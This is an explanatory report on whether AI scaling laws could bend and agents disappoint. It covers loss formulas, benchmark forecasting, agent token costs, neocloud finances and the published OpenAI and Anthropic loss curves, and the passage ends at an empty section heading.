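# Whether AI scaling laws could bend and agents disappoint, and how the losses would be linked across AI-dependent investments

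## Scaling laws, AI agents and the investments that rest on them

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how an AI model's prediction error falls as the model gets larger, trains on more data or uses more computing power ("compute"). AI developers and the companies that finance them have spent heavily because they expect models to keep improving along such curves. They also expect AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to do enough paid work to cover the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. Skeptics fear that improvement will slow, agents will disappoint, and the losses will then hit many investors at the same time.

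### How developers make a large model

Most of what a modern model can do comes from pretraining, a fairly simple process that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to make that token slightly more probable next time. A leading developer repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips to produce a base model.

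Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, while 0.9 gives 0.11 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

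Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Loss also measures compression, because a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit to store and a less probable token takes more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes loss in these terms, as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text.

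A scaling law connects this number to what the developer puts in. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which doubling the size of the model multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−α</sup>, where α is a small positive number that researchers estimate from earlier models. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss would take ten doublings, or a model roughly a thousand times as large. Steady progress therefore requires multiplying the inputs, which is why the sums involved are so large. The formula appeals to developers because it lets them estimate the improvement before they pay for the training run.

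A base model only continues text. To make it useful, developers add a second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning (RL) plays a large part. The model practises tasks, and training software rewards it for success. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn at this stage, which Kaplan says includes solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant.

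Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question or do a job. The model needs a new pass through the network for each token it produces, so the cost grows with the number of users and the length of the output. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more inference compute than models that answer at once. Training and inference also compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, cites an estimate that inference took up 44% of OpenAI's compute.

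### Why agents need more compute than chat

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a file system, and work through a task with many steps. A coding agent might open a project's files, look for the cause of a bug, edit the code and run the tests, then start again if the tests fail. The agent works in rounds. In each one, the model produces a response, and the software carries out any action it calls for and adds the result to the record of the task. The whole record then goes back into the model for the next round.

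This last step requires the most processing. Suppose the task description is 1,000 tokens long and each round adds another 1,000. In round 50 the model has to process 50,000 tokens before it produces anything. Over all 50 rounds it processes 1,275,000 tokens, although the finished record is only about 51,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of rounds would roughly quadruple the processing.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect by running eight models as agents on 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round coding conversation. The multiple depends heavily on what is being compared. NVIDIA quotes an Anthropic estimate that multi-agent systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Token counts also overstate the cost, because providers can store their processing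 of earlier text and charge less when that text is sent again. Even with that saving, Bai and colleagues found that the text going into the model cost more than the text coming out.

In their experiment, runs of an agent on the same task could differ by up to 30 times in the tokens they used, which makes it risky to sell agent work at a fixed price. The most expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than those of middling cost, and customers who pay by the token pay for failures too. For owners of computers, however, all this processing adds to demand. The research group Epoch AI argues that, if recent trends continue, agents will soon need more compute than is available and the price of the best models will rise.

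### Who builds, who rents and who lends

A business that uses an agent usually pays an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer passes much of the money on to whoever owns the computers it uses. The owner is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers. The main hyperscalers are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Alphabet, which owns Google, is both a developer and an owner of the computers. The owner may also be a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* names CoreWeave, Lambda, Voltage Park and Crusoe, and describes CoreWeave, the largest, as spending aggressively on chips while signing long-term contracts with big customers.

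The owners' suppliers include NVIDIA and its competitors, which design the processors, and companies such as SK Hynix and Micron, which make the fast memory that goes with them. Some hyperscalers and neoclouds lease their buildings from data-center owners, which are in effect property companies. Banks, bond investors and private credit funds lend at nearly every stage, sometimes with the chips as collateral.

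Most of what the owners spend is capital expenditure, which buys things that last several years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost over those years and call each year's share depreciation. The buyer pays at the start but earns the money back over the equipment's life, so the parties to a purchase carry quite different risks. NVIDIA is paid soon after it ships the chips. The neocloud that bought them needs years of rental income to make a profit, and its lender needs the neocloud to stay in business that long.

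### The argument in four claims

The worry about AI investment is really a chain of separate claims:

1. **Returns to scaling fall below trend.** More compute, data and better algorithms bring less improvement than past curves predict.
2. **Agents then do too little paid work.** They stay too unreliable or too expensive for the jobs that developers hoped to sell.
3. **Revenue falls short of commitments.** Developers and their landlords cannot cover what they have promised to pay for chips, buildings and loans.
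4. **The losses strike many holdings together.** Shares, loans and properties that looked like separate investments lose value at once, because all of them depended on demand for AI.

A chain of claims is less likely to be true than it sounds when told as a story. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investor gives claim 1 a probability of 30%, claim 2 a probability of 60% if claim 1 is true, claim 3 a probability of 70% if the first two are true, and claim 4 a probability of 80% if the first three are. The chance that all four are true is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 10%. But the chance of large, linked losses is higher than 10%, because claims 3 and 4 could come true even if claim 1 or claim 2 is false.

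### Where the chain can break, and how to skip a link

Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false. A model can become more useful even if its pretraining doesn't improve, because developers can do more RL or let it reason for longer. Something like this seems to have happened already. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning. Headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, but according to Transformer, developers were short of chips for the next big pretraining run and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Such an input slowdown, in which a developer stops moving along the curve for a while, doesn't show whether the curve itself has changed. Customers are also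 still learning to use the models they have, so paid work could grow for some years even if no better model arrived.

Agents could disappoint even if scaling laws hold. A scaling law forecasts a model's average prediction error, which is not what customers pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains matched the scaling laws. An agent might likewise improve as predicted and still cost too much per finished task, or need so much checking that the employer saves nothing.

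Whether AI disappoints investors depends on what they paid for. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, drew up scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one, progress slows and the AI systems of 2030 resemble useful assistants. In another, progress stays rapid and they resemble expert collaborators, able to do many professional tasks that take a person a month. AI improves in both scenarios, but investors who paid for expert collaborators and got useful assistants would still face a capability shortfall, meaning that AI does less than they expected when they committed the money.

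Claim 2 need not lead to claim 3 either. Developers also sell chat subscriptions and can sell advertising, and a company with flexible commitments can reduce them before payments are due.

Claim 3 can come true while AI keeps improving, and expensive borrowing is probably the easiest route to see. *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, by the consultancy McKinsey, calculates that when a single AI chip is rented out, about 62 cents of each dollar of rent remain after running costs, and 8 cents after depreciation. The calculation covers five years and assumes that the owner borrows nothing. Depreciation of 54 cents a year for five years implies equipment worth about $2.70 for each dollar of yearly rent. An owner who borrowed all of it would pay 2.7 cents in the first year for every percentage point of interest, so a rate of 3% would wipe out that year's profit. McKinsey adds that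 returns go flat if rents fall slightly or if customers use less than 80% of the capacity, and a neocloud could run into either problem because its competitors had built too much.

Trouble can also stay within one company, which would make claim 4 false. If one developer loses its customers to another, chip makers' sales may barely change. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, a new owner can run the same chips at a lower rent, which hurts the old lenders but helps customers. Losses spread widely when overall demand for AI computing falls, or when contracts and loans link companies so closely that one default causes the next.

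The chain can also run in reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if the investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may sharply reduce their spending on scale, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute behind recent progress would slow substantially. Models would then improve more slowly because the money had run out. From outside, this could look very much like claim 1, even though cause and effect would be reversed.

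As of December 2026, the published pretraining figures are evidence against claim 1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The other three claims are harder to settle, because much of the equipment has yet to earn back its cost and better prediction does not by itself bring in the revenue needed to repay loans.

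## What it would mean for a scaling law to bend

The claim that returns to scaling will fall below trend needs an exact trend to fall below. The best-known candidate is a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the pretraining loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from its limited training data.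 A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%, but neither changes E.

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over a ten-millionfold range. They advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and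 about four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

### Diminishing returns without a bend

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a tenfold increase, shared equally, makes each of them about 3.2 times larger. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Improvement |
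|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | – |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last even though the scaling law has not bent. A developer who pays for a thousand times more compute lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 5.9.

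Researchers usually plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* objects that this makes the graphs of Kaplan and colleagues look deceptively like steady progress without diminishing returns. Logarithmic axes can also make a scaling law seem to bend when it hasn't. If the loss has a floor that nobody has subtracted, the line flattens as it nears the floor, even though the formula still holds exactly.

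A report of "diminishing returns" is not news by itself. The writer Gwern wrote in a November 2024 comment under Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that returns in AI have always diminished, and that developers used the known power laws to plan their models. In the blog entry *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern argues that the concern should be results worse than those power laws predict. Here, a scaling law bends when results become worse than it predicts and stay that way.

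### How well anyone knows the curve

We can say that results are worse than predicted only if we trust the prediction. The constants in the table, such as the floor, are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from a chart, reading each model's loss off the color of its dot. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, rather than 1.69. They traced the difference to the original fitting software stopping too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and to the paper rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

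Errors in a scaling law's fitted constants can be mistaken for a bend. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and a thousand times more compute lowers it to 1.86. The published constants give 1.78 for that larger run, which is below the lowest loss any model could reach under the newer fit. A developer who trusted the published constants and then measured 1.86 might announce that scaling had failed, when the original curve fitting was at fault.

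Better software would only partly solve the problem, because different curves can pass almost equally close to the same points. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows this with artificial data. When extended to 300 times the training range, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed for a given loss. The paper also takes four real sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, and looks for alternatives that fit at least as well as the standard method's result. These differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard method missed the best fit, but the artificial example shows that much of it would remain. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend forecasting with the whole band of near-best curves. A result would then be good evidence of a bend only if it fell outside that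 band.

Estimates of the floor still rest on extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text. Measuring loss per byte allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The best released base model it compares, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, more scaling could reduce that model's loss on this text by only about 7%. But *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which fits similar laws to models that handle images and text, warns that its floor is an assumption and that finite training runs do not show where the curve ends.

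### Four events that people call a slowdown

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had not performed as well as the company wanted. Gwern complained that nobody could tell from this and similar rumors what had gone wrong. The model may have predicted text worse than it should have, the company may not have used much more compute, or the model may have predicted text as well as planned but done no better on tests. Each of these has a different cause and different implications for the future of AI.

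It helps to keep four events apart:

- A bend: the developer supplies the planned compute and data, and loss is higher than the formula predicts, run after run.
- Nearing the floor: loss follows the formula, but so little of it remains above E that further scaling hardly matters.
- An input slowdown: compute, data or algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly, so the developer moves along the same curve at a lower speed.
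- Weak transfer: loss keeps falling as predicted, but success at tasks does not follow.

Four invented companies show the difference, using the published constants.

Aster trains a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute and expects a loss of 1.86. It gets 1.90, which the formula predicts for only three times Chinchilla's compute. One bad run would be weak evidence of a bend, but Aster's next two models, both larger, also do worse than predicted. The scaling law has probably bent, though Aster should rule out a software fault, worse data and a poorly fitted curve before concluding that.

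Suppose an AI developer, Birch, has reduced its model's loss to 1.72, within 0.03 of the floor. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 1.71, exactly as the scaling law predicted, and Birch's managers decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. But to get that close to the floor, Birch must have used more than a million times Chinchilla's compute. With the refitted constants, which put the floor higher, getting within 0.03 of it would still take about ten thousand times Chinchilla's compute. On either fit, getting that close would be very expensive.

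Cedar planned to use ten times more compute but couldn't get enough chips, so it only doubled its compute. Loss falls from 1.94 to 1.91. Investors are right to call the new model disappointing, but its loss is what the formula predicts for that much compute, and Cedar would be back on schedule if it got the chips.

Dogwood's new model reaches a loss of 1.86, as planned. The company sells software that checks contracts, and the new model gets 60% of them right, the same as the old one. Because loss is an average over tokens, a model can improve on 99 tokens in every hundred and get no better at the one that decides whether a contract check is correct. Dogwood's problem is weak transfer from lower loss to better contract checking, which a chart of its loss would not show.

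In real cases, these events can look alike. Suppose a company keeps making its model larger but has run out of new text and stays at 1.4 trillion tokens. The data term stays at 0.163, so loss cannot fall below 1.85, however large the model. Plotted against compute, loss would flatten just as it would if the law had failed or loss had reached its floor. But the cause would be that data, one of the two inputs, had stopped growing, and more of it would restart progress.

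Changing the test can also make progress appear to slow. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss at 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.675 on a collection of books. A developer who switched from the code to the books would see loss double with the same model. Showing that a scaling law has bent therefore requires the same test text, comparable training data and a formula fitted in advance.

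These distinctions matter a great deal to someone who has lent money against chips. An input slowdown may end when supply recovers, but a bend lowers the value of future training runs at every company that uses the same methods, at least until someone finds better ones. Weak transfer is perhaps the worst of the four for an investor, because the number that developers use to plan their spending would still look good.

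### A break that earlier runs cannot show

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no way to represent a bend, because its exponents never change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that does. With a single break it is:

y = a + b x<sup>−c₀</sup> (1 + (x/d)<sup>1/f</sup>)<sup>−c₁f</sup>

Here y is the measure of performance, such as loss, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as compute. The constant a is the limit, like E above, and b sets the height of the curve. The break happens around x = d. Well before it, the part in brackets is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well after it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Progress after the break is faster if c₁ is positive, while a negative c₁ bends the curve toward slower progress. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, with a small f giving a sharp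 corner. A curve with several breaks has one such bracket for each break, all multiplied together.

An invented example shows how little warning a sharp bend gives. If c₀ is 0.15, c₁ is −0.10 and f is 0.2, the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.05 after the break. At one tenth of the break's compute, the loss above the limit is only two parts in ten million higher than the old power law predicts, which no laboratory could detect. At ten times the break's compute, it is 26% higher. With a gentler bend, where f is 1, the difference at one tenth of the break's compute would be about 1%, and a careful developer might notice it in time.

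Caballero and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained a small model to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and repeated the experiment more than a thousand times at each size to average out luck. At around 415 examples the curve broke and the model began to improve much faster. They could predict the later part of the curve only if they had results from 720 examples or more. When they removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula, they still needed points from about 415 examples upward, so even perfect measurements from before the sharp break would not have revealed it.

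In the paper's tests, the broken law extrapolated better than four simpler formulas, giving the most accurate forecast on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks, against 14% and 10% for the runners-up. But the fitted points generally included the region around a break, so most of this success came from predicting what happens after a change already present in the data. According to the paper, no method exists for extrapolating past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run.

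Developers therefore can't use a smooth curve to prove that the next, much larger run will stay on it. Skeptics can't use it as evidence of a coming break either, and a hidden break could just as well improve performance, as it did in the addition task. Anyone who expects a bend needs a reason from outside the curve, such as a shortage of useful data.

### Whether lower loss brings better scores

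A forecast of a model's loss is useful to an investor only if models succeed at more tasks as loss falls. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are a first check on whether they do, and there are good reasons the link might be imprecise.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 0.50 to the most likely wrong answer. More training changes these to 0.30 and 0.31. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 1.10, but the model still scores 0 because only its top answer counts. A little more training changes the probabilities to 0.32 and 0.30. The loss falls by another 0.06, and the score rises from 0 to 1. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes the difficulty of predicting what the largest models will be able to do to this scoring step.

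*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by the shape of their curves. Only 18 (39%) showed scores improving smoothly enough with falling loss to support a simple forecast. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one reading-comprehension task, switching from web text to program code reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

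The 39% counts only tasks that were easy to forecast, so a task that a model learns suddenly is excluded even though the model has improved. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared their results on ten tasks with those of a second study, which used models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that three tasks had a different pattern there. Performance on one question-answering task rose and fell in the first study but scaled predictably in the second. Another task seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

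Later work suggests that how well loss tracks capability depends largely on the training data. According to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some of these models trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases, yet on every task all the runs fell on a single curve, with better scores at lower loss. This makes loss a more reliable guide for a laboratory comparing its own experiments than for an outsider comparing two generations of a commercial model, because developers are always changing their data.

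Benchmark accuracy can also be predicted directly from compute, without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using 130 experiments at Apple on models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is −log Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>, where Q is accuracy (corrected for lucky guesses), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues, which has more constants to adjust, did slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points.

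This is a good result, but it has two limits. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the method cannot predict when a model will begin to learn a task it now fails completely. A factor of 6.7 is also a modest step for an industry that plans in factors of ten or more.

Other successful forecasts also depend on choosing the right tasks. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a paper from ByteDance, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) group test questions by how their difficulty changes with scale, predict performance on the groups that scale predictably, and convert these predictions into a score for the full test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses compute to predict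 the loss on correct answers, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. It scales the result from 17 selected tasks up to a full benchmark, for which it predicted a score of 0.384. The trained model scored 0.387. Aggregate scores on familiar kinds of question seem fairly predictable over short extrapolations, while scores on single tasks often are not.

These studies all measure models soon after pretraining, but customers use models that have been trained further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers models closer to the ones customers use. It collects scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to early 2026, nearly all open-weight models that anyone can download. Average performance at a given amount of compute varies too much to be useful, so the paper estimates the score that 98% of models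 stay below, which is roughly the best a developer can expect. This boundary follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. For a model pretrained with 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept beating the old boundary.

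The stability is weaker evidence about future scaling than it might appear. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it tested whether old curves hold for newer models of similar scale, not for much larger ones. A prediction that ignored compute was also fairly accurate, missing by 3.6 points on average compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

The paper's most useful finding for investors may be that some benchmarks depend on model size more than others. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Better training methods let small models do mathematics that once seemed to need far more scale. A developer that spent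 heavily on size to lead in mathematics could therefore lose that lead to a much cheaper model, even if its scaling law never bent.

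## What the published loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their commercial models in late 2026, so outsiders can now check whether pretraining slowed at two of the leading developers. For the two years before that, people relied on leaks and product reviews to argue about whether there was a slowdown.

### What people believed in 2024 and 2025

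The argument began with Orion, the OpenAI model whose weak results reached the press in November 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that May to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. The news site The Information reported that Orion beat earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* The same report described Orion as better with language but not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*.

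Other companies seemed to have similar trouble. Understanding AI noted that Google and Anthropic had updated their small and medium-sized models but not yet their largest ones. Sparks (2024) concluded in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that the era of exponential growth in AI might be ending. Platformer pointed out that, if so, the company that spent the most money the fastest might no longer win. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that journalists were relying on noisy leaks with little detail about what had failed.

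OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining, but Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed, saying in an interview reported by The Decoder that the model was the next order of magnitude in scale and had improved as much as the company's projections implied. The Decoder also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model from Anthropic, did better in many areas.

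Chen and the disappointed customers could both have been right, because a model can follow its scaling law and still be poor value. But nobody outside OpenAI could check Chen's claim. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the team that trained GPT-4.5 had largely stopped trusting public benchmarks, since a model trained on much of the internet may already have seen the questions. The team relied instead on loss measured on private code that it had kept out of the training data.

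### OpenAI's thirteen models

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of this kind. They cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, and each model had to predict the same fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. An article from a Chinese AI news outlet, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values for several later models:

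| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

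Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Some of this flatness probably comes from reusing base models. The table lists models by release date, and o1 and o3 are reasoning models that OpenAI seems to have built on much the same base as GPT-4o. A developer that spends a year improving its post-training will show no progress on this chart, whether or not it could have trained a better base model.

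Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, and their co-author fitted two straight lines to the series, joined in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year along the first line and about 0.156 a year along the second, hence the sevenfold acceleration. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a gap OpenAI would need about 16 months to close at the old pace and about ten weeks at the new one.

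The "seven times" figure is imprecise. METR's own range is about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish technology site Techkoll. Small changes in the earlier slope change the ratio a lot because that slope is so close to zero. If the first line fell by 0.016 a year instead of 0.022, and the second stayed the same, the ratio would be almost ten.

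Even a fourfold acceleration is hard to explain by a scaling law alone, because steady growth in compute and data should bring smaller improvements each year. For the improvements to grow, OpenAI must have increased its inputs faster than before, found better methods, or changed something about the measurement.

### Why the benchmarks show no matching jump

Benchmark scores have so far not shown the several-fold speedup one might expect if base models had suddenly begun improving that much faster. According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in trend in early 2026 in either of two indices that combine many benchmarks, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own equivalent.

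Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on December 5, 2026. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, which loss does not capture. A model that can write out its reasoning, notice a mistake and try again will score higher on a benchmark than one that can't, even if the two are equally good at predicting the next token. The indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the scores reflect both kinds of progress. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens during the flat years and mainly in prediction afterwards, and their index scores rose without an obvious break.

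The timing fits this explanation, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures had already sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, a time when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, and it comes from a series of notes that METR describes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Whether or not it is right, the sevenfold figure does not show that AI capabilities are improving seven times faster.

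### Anthropic's series

Anthropic followed on December 4, when Kaplan published the company's own loss curve. 机器之心 reads these values from it:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
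| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

This curve also has a flat stretch, across the three Sonnet models, though it lasted months rather than years. The Sonnets became much more capable in that time, which is another reason not to treat loss as a complete measure of progress.

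Whether Anthropic's loss has fallen faster recently depends largely on which models are counted. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. This comparison slightly favors the later period because it compares an unreleased model with released ones. The best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss only 0.013 below Mythos Preview's, about half the internal model's improvement. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

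Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains. The losses in the two tables, 0.237 for Anthropic and 0.761 for OpenAI, therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times better. Suppose that a model's total loss on a file of code is 240. If the file has 300 tokens and 1,200 characters, the same predictions give a loss of 0.80 per token or 0.20 per character. The choice of text also affects the loss, as Chinchilla's very different losses on code and books showed.

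### How far the objections reach

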